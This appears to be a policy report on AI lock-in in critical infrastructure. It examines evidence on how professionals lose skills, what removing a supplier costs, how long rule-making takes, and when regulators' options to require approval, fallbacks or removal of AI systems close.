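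None of this tested whether the military could work without AI. Michael concluded from the dispute that relying on one model had been a mistake and that the Pentagon should use several. That should make each supplier easier to remove, but it wouldn't preserve manual skills. At the conference where Michael spoke, another official described telling staff not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once. The Pentagon may well have ended the year more dependent on AI overall, even if it was less dependent on Anthropic.

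A Pentagon official told Reuters that staff had gone back to searching some large datasets by hand, using tools such as Microsoft Excel. This is a small example of going back to work without AI, rather than switching vendors. For those tasks, at least, people could still do the work, though more slowly. The grid operator could replace one vendor's demand forecast with another's in months, but forecasting without AI would require people who still knew how to do it.

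### What happens to skills

Evidence on how quickly professionals lose skills comes mainly from outside infrastructure. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths on screen during bowel examinations. Doctors used it for only some patients. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

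Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. If AI caused the drop, skills or attention can weaken within months, well before an experienced worker retires.

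The study's design can't establish that using AI caused the doctors' performance to decline. Clinics did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI, and they carried out many more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been busier or the patients different. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, less than before they had it. That difference could be due to chance, but a change in something other than AI use could also explain it. The study also did not test whether performance recovered after a period without AI, which greatly affects how much it would take to restore a fallback.

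Airline pilots are a closer match for control-room staff, although the automation in their cockpits is conventional. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots had kept most of their skill at scanning instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, planning the next step and recognising failed instruments. The study cannot show how fast those skills faded, because it was small and did not test the pilots before they began using automation.

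Results from medicine may not carry over to control rooms. A doctor may never learn about a missed growth, while a forecaster finds out the next day how wrong a forecast was, which should help maintain skills. But the Polish doctors kept performing examinations, half of them without help, whereas a forecaster at stage three may not produce a forecast for years. The pilot study suggests that an operator testing its fallback should have staff diagnose a fault and plan a response, because testing only their use of the manual controls would miss the weaker skills.

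*Position*, a paper by Kim, Lee and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that "AI lock-in" is already under way, meaning that heavy reliance on AI erodes human skills and the capacity to function independently, leaving people, organisations and countries vulnerable when AI becomes unavailable. It says that service disruptions or geopolitical conflict could make the damage much worse, and calls on safety researchers to address the problem before dependence becomes irreversible. As a position paper, it makes its case largely through detailed scenarios, from individual skill loss to national infrastructure failures. These show how lock-in could develop but not how fast it is developing, which we would need to know to estimate when governance options close.

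### Actual costs and the assumed growth rates

| Removal | Ordered | Deadline | Progress | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei in British 5G networks | July 2020 | End of 2027 (7.5 years) | Unfinished after more than six years | About £2 billion expected |
| Chinese equipment in US networks | Law passed in 2020 | May 2026 for most carriers, with extensions | 42% of smaller carriers' projects complete by June 2026 | $4.98 billion approved |
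| Claude at the Pentagon | February 2026 | About 1 September 2026 | Ended by 5 October 2026, according to the Pentagon | No official figure found |
| Claude at civilian agencies | February 2026 | Immediate | Many blocked it within days; a court suspended the order in March | No official figure found |
| Any AI system, with a return to manual work | No case found | None | None | Unknown |

The reversal-cost formula uses growth rates of 0.1 to 0.5 a year. Over the seven and a half years to Britain's deadline, the lower rate would turn £2 billion into about £4 billion, and the higher rate would turn it into £85 billion. The higher figure is absurd, because British operators have already done much of the work. In the American programme, $4.98 billion would have grown between July 2022 and April 2025 to $6.6 billion at the lower rate and almost $20 billion at the higher. Instead, the FCC funded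 smaller carriers at their original estimates, and they then finished dozens of projects. Some complained of higher prices and may have paid part of the bill themselves, but a fourfold increase would have been obvious.

Estimates of the cost of removal rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, probably mostly because they counted more equipment and priced it better, not because the same equipment became harder to remove. In September 2020 the FCC reported that carriers expected removal to cost about $1.8 billion. By July 2022 the approved estimates came to $4.98 billion, which implies a growth rate of about 0.54 a year. Between those dates Congress made larger carriers eligible, and the later estimates were more detailed.

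These comparisons are a fair test only of what happens after an authority has acted. Once Britain had banned new purchases of Huawei equipment, operators had little reason to build anything more around it. An unrestricted AI system can keep gaining users and workflows, and the cost of removing it may rise quickly as it does. Measuring that rise would require two estimates of the cost of removing the same system, made a few years apart with no ban in between. Nobody seems to have published even one estimate of the cost of returning to manual work.

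## How long rules take, and whether options reopen

British ministers took more than two years to turn their decision on Huawei into binding orders. Most rules take longer because they start as proposals that are still open to debate. The earlier examples used four years as the time needed to make a binding rule. Recent rules in Europe, Britain and the United States suggest that this is close to the fastest an authority can expect when it needs new powers.

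### The EU's rules for AI in infrastructure

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act became law in June 2024, and its requirements for high-risk AI, including safety components in critical infrastructure, were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

Legislators then postponed the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets a new date of 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that National Law Review says includes critical infrastructure. AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws has until August 2028. The change came "at the very last minute", according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The regulation was published nine days before the old deadline.

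The law's duties will now become enforceable 6.6 years after it was proposed, up from the 5.3 years originally planned. Legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and testing arrangements. Passing the law took just over three years, and preparing to apply it will take more than three more.

The December 2027 deadline also exempts any system already on the market by then, until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that has sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones. Only systems meant for public authorities must comply even if their design doesn't change, by August 2030. A private grid operator could therefore install an AI controller in November 2027 and never have to put it through the new checks. Frequent software updates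 may end many of these exemptions early, but the exemption also gives suppliers a reason to delay major updates, including ones that would make a system safer.

Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant solely to improve performance or efficiency does not qualify. A demand forecast sold as a way to cut costs would not have a safety function, although it might still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

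A recital in the original Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. Read literally, this excludes an AI system at stage four, because the grid could not run without it.

### A standard for the American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the US high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. One recent standard, CIP-015-1, requires operators to watch for intruders inside their control networks. It isn't about AI, but a federal rule on how grid operators use AI would probably go through the same process.

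The process began in February 2023, when FERC published *Internal Network Security Monitoring for High and Medium Impact Bulk Electric System* (2023), an order that gave NERC 15 months from its effective date to write the standard. NERC submitted the standard in June 2024, and FERC conditionally approved it a year later (Georgoulis, *Internal Network Security Monitoring*). The approval took effect on 2 September 2025 (Federal Register, *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1*, 2025). Under the timetable in Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*, certain control centres must comply from 1 October 2028, the start of the first calendar quarter at least 36 months after the approval took effect, and other operators get two more years.

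The first duties will therefore begin about five years and eight months after the order, and the last after seven years and eight months. Drafting took 16 months and FERC's review took 12. Operators have most of the remaining time to prepare, so writing standards faster would shorten the total only a little.

Even drafting is hard to speed up. A standard needs a two-thirds weighted vote from a body that includes the companies it will bind, and the average project takes three ballots. NERC's *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) found that changes made in 2023 had saved 45 of 819 days of additional comment periods and 10 of 489 days of final ballots. One clarification seems to have backfired. A committee had insisted on the longer comment procedure for 3 of 16 proposals that NERC staff thought could take the shorter one, and after the clarification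 it did so for 5 of 6.

NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) adds that in 2024 its board twice invoked a special power it had not used for over a decade, because the ordinary process had failed to produce standards that FERC ordered. NERC is now preparing larger changes. MRO's *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (2026) describes simpler balloting and a faster path for urgent projects, with draft rules out for comment in May and June 2026.

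CIP-015-1 was a priority with a deadline from FERC, so a standard without a deadline could easily take longer. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* mentions rules on virtualisation (running several computers as software on one machine) that came out of a NERC project dating from 2016 and take effect in July 2028.

### Suppliers critical to British finance

Britain's regime for overseeing technology companies that many banks rely on took less time. The Treasury proposed it in June 2022, about a year after the Bank of England called for further measures, and Parliament passed the necessary law in 2023. The regulators' detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains that they apply to a company only once the Treasury has designated it. In July 2026 the Treasury designated the first four, the cloud businesses of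 Amazon, Google and Microsoft and the British arm of Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

| Rule | Formal start | Final text | First duties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for AI in critical infrastructure | April 2021 | June 2024, amended July 2026 | December 2027 | 6.6 years |
| American grid standard CIP-015-1 | February 2023 | June 2025 | October 2028 | 5.6 years |
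| British oversight of critical suppliers | June 2022 | November 2024 | July 2026 | 4.1 years |

These totals leave out the studies and lobbying that came before each formal start. But the next British designation should be much quicker than the first. The process is planned to take six months (Linklaters, *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*), and the law does not limit the number of designations (HM Treasury, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, 2026). If banks came to rely on one company's AI models, the Treasury could probably bring that company under oversight within a year.

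An authority can therefore do the slow part before it knows which supplier will matter. That eases the Collingridge dilemma somewhat, because general powers require less foresight than detailed rules. But the British powers cover only the resilience of a supplier's services to finance, and they don't let regulators approve an AI model before banks use it.

### Assessments without probabilities

An executive order of October 2023 gave the American agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector 90 days to assess the risks of AI, and the results were poor. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviewed the 17 assessments they produced. All listed uses of AI, but only one estimated how likely any harm was. None fully evaluated the level of risk, which requires both the likelihood and the size of the harm. Ten did not match any safeguards to particular risks.

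The agencies blamed the short deadline and a lack of data. GAO also faulted the Department of Homeland Security for not asking for likelihoods or levels of risk in its guidance. A revised template in August 2024 fixed some of the gaps. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to fix the rest and expected to issue new guidance by 31 March 2025.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due. It is unclear from the public record whether the department ever issued the guidance. A regulator needs an estimate of likelihood to judge how much a fallback is worth and how much disruption to accept to remove a system.

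### The five options on a five-year clock

Suppose every grid operator starts using AI forecasts today. Suppose also that the people who could forecast without AI have left after three years, that the operators depend on AI after five, and that a rule based on a new law takes four to six years. The table shows the latest date an authority could start work on each option. These are round numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured how long dependence takes to develop.

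| Option | Time to make the rule | When it must be in force | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | 4 to 6 years | Year 5 | Between a year ago and a year from now |
| Design requirements | 4 to 6 years | Year 5, or year 10 if operators replace their systems then | As for approval, or 4 to 6 years from now |
| Purchasing conditions | 1 year | Year 2, to reach every three-year contract by year 5 | A year from now |
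| Mandatory fallback | 1 year with existing powers, 4 to 6 with a new law | Year 3 | 2 years from now, or 1 to 3 years ago |
| Removal, with a return to manual work | Days to 2 years for the order | Year 3 | 1 to 3 years from now |

The regulator will lose the option of approving systems before use unless it starts drafting a rule almost immediately. If it started now, a rule that took four years would arrive a year before the deadline, and one that took six would arrive a year after it. Even by year four, most systems will already be in service, so in practice the regulator would be deciding whether operators may keep using them. Approving the first systems before they went live would have required a rule to be in force today.

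Design requirements take as long to make, but authorities get another chance to apply them whenever operators replace their equipment. If operators replace it in year ten, an authority that missed the first generation can still set requirements for the next. Similarly, an old system that is exempt from the EU's Act comes under it after a significant redesign.

Purchasing conditions are the easiest rules to make in time. The executive order of October 2023 led, 11 months later, to a September 2024 memo on how federal agencies should buy AI. A regulator that could write contract terms for grid operators in a year could start as late as year four and still cover contracts signed in year five. Reaching every operator takes longer. If contracts last three years, the regulator must start within a year. If they last five years and renewals are spread evenly, a rule started today would miss the 20%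 of contracts that come up for renewal after year five.

Mandatory fallback has the tightest deadline because the rule must take effect before the experienced staff leave. A new law would be too late even if work began today, though the authority could still order operators to rebuild a forecasting team at greater expense. A regulator with existing powers could act much sooner. New York's utility commission gave companies 60 days to list their AI systems, and a similar commission might be able to require a second forecasting method within a year.

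An authority with the power to order the removal of an AI system can do so quickly, as the president did with Claude in a single day. But if it wants operators to return to manual work, it has to act while they still employ people who can do it. Replacing one AI supplier with another has no such deadline if a suitable rival exists.

For operators that started in late 2023, every date in the table moves three years earlier. An authority starting now could still set conditions on contracts they have yet to sign and set design requirements for the systems they buy next. To order a return to manual work, it would have to act almost immediately, before the last experienced staff left. If dependence instead took ten years to develop and the staff stayed for six, a regulator could wait another four years before starting on an approval rule and still finish in time. The order in which the options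 close is more reliable than any of the dates.

### After the flash crash

Those deadlines assume that closed options stay closed. Stock trading is a useful test of that assumption, because American regulators wrote many of their rules for automated trading after the markets had come to depend on it.

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 9% during the day, much of it within minutes, and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. Investigators from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the futures regulator found that a large automated sale of futures contracts in an already volatile market had set off the fall, and that other firms' algorithms had amplified it.

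| Measure | Adopted or approved | In force | Time after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute pause in a large company's shares after a 10% move | June 2010 | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Ban on "stub quotes", placeholder prices far from the market | November 2010 | December 2010 | 7 months |
| Risk checks before a broker's orders reach an exchange | November 2010 | From July 2011 | 14 months |
| Price bands outside which a share cannot trade | May 2012 | From April 2013 | 2.9 years |
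| Testing, backup and incident reporting for exchanges' systems | November 2014 | November 2015 | 5.5 years |
| A single record of orders and trades across markets | July 2012 | Brokers' reports from June 2020 | 10 years |

The trading pauses came quickly because the SEC already supervised the exchanges, and the exchanges could stop trading with their existing software. Regulators had also used market-wide halts since the crash of 1987. The rules for exchanges' own systems took 5.5 years, about as long as the grid standard. An accident can remove political opposition in a week, but engineers still need time to build and test what the rule requires.

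Regulators and exchanges had to adjust some of the safeguards after 24 August 2015, when a steep fall at the opening set off more than 1,200 trading halts in individual shares and funds. The halts made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth. The SEC had also revised the rules for market-wide halts after the flash crash. In March 2020, these halts stopped trading four times as share prices collapsed, and the market reopened in an orderly way each time.

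### Whether an accident reopens an option

People who doubt that governance options close permanently can point to this record. An accident can quickly make an authority willing to accept higher costs. Congress went decades without requiring automatic braking on railways, then required it a month after a fatal collision.

Under the reversal-cost formula, a higher limit can reopen the option of removal if the cost grows slowly enough. At a growth rate of 0.23 a year and a limit of five times the starting cost, removal closes after seven years. By year eight the cost is 6.3 times the starting cost, so if an accident that year doubles the limit to ten times, removal becomes affordable again until year ten. At a growth rate of 0.5, the cost would already be 55 times the starting cost by year eight, and removal would remain unaffordable even with the doubled limit.

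A good reply to this argument is that every measure in the table made automated trading safer, but none gave anyone a realistic way to do without it. Even the backup that the SEC required of exchanges is another set of computers. When Covid-19 closed the New York Stock Exchange's floor in March 2020, the exchange carried on electronically for two months, but nobody has tried shutting down the electronic systems and trading only on the floor. On this view, an accident reopens the option of imposing design requirements but not the option of removing automated trading.

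Nuclear power in Japan is a counterexample. Before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, reactors produced more than a quarter of the country's electricity. From September 2013 to August 2015 they produced none. Utilities ran old oil and gas plants more, the country imported more fuel, and customers used less electricity. This was very expensive, but Japan could do without nuclear power, which had been part of its grid for decades, because it still had the older plants and people who could run them.

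Exchanges had no such reserve of floor traders by 2010. Whether an accident can make removal an option again therefore seems to depend largely on how much fallback capacity is left when it happens. A blackout in year two might lead the regulator to switch off the grid operator's AI, while the same blackout in year six would probably lead to better logs, tighter limits and a second AI forecast from another supplier.

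Another drawback of waiting for an accident is that someone then has to establish that AI caused it. Investigators needed nearly five months to explain the flash crash, even with detailed trading records. According to the expert Wilden quoted, most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. If investigators can't tell whether the forecast or the operator was at fault, the accident may lead to an argument about blame instead of a new rule. It is therefore worth requiring logs early, partly because they keep other options open.

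### The cost of regulating on a mistaken forecast

An authority can start early to act before an option closes, but because closing dates are uncertain, it also has to consider what happens if the forecast behind an early rule is wrong.

In 1978, after years of shortages, the US Congress largely barred new power plants from burning oil or natural gas because it assumed gas would remain scarce. Supplies recovered once the government relaxed price controls, and Congress repealed the ban in 1987. By then, utilities had built coal plants designed to last for decades. The ban was meant to prevent dependence on a scarce fuel, but it helped deepen dependence on coal, which is dirtier than gas. A regulator that discouraged grid operators from using AI forecasts could make a similar mistake if the operators responded by keeping more gas plants on standby.

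The AI Act shows smaller drawbacks of regulating early. When the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, legislators conceded that compliance had been a heavier burden than expected. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money sooner than necessary, sometimes before there were standards to follow. Companies that had waited lost nothing, so more may wait next time. The Commission's 2021 proposal also had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during negotiations after ChatGPT appeared.

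Neither case is an argument against all early rules, because some cost much less than others when the prediction behind them is wrong. Suppose an AI forecast saves a grid operator $3 million a year, and a second forecasting desk, staffed by people, costs $1 million a year. An approval process that delays the AI by two years would cost the operator $6 million in lost savings. If the regulator instead required the second desk, the operator could use the AI immediately and run the desk for six years for the same money. The desk would keep human forecasters in place in case the fear of dependence is justified, and if the fear is mistaken, the regulator can drop the requirement and the operator can close the desk.

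A mistaken rule also does less harm if the authority can correct it quickly. The ban on gas lasted nine years. EU legislators took about eight months to propose and pass their postponement, and the White House replaced its 2024 purchasing memo after just over six months. But because a memo is easy to change, a new administration can drop a sound rule as easily as a bad one. If a fallback requirement expired after three years unless renewed, a wrong forecast would cost each operator at most $3 million. However, the regulator would have to decide on renewal before the staff started looking for other jobs.
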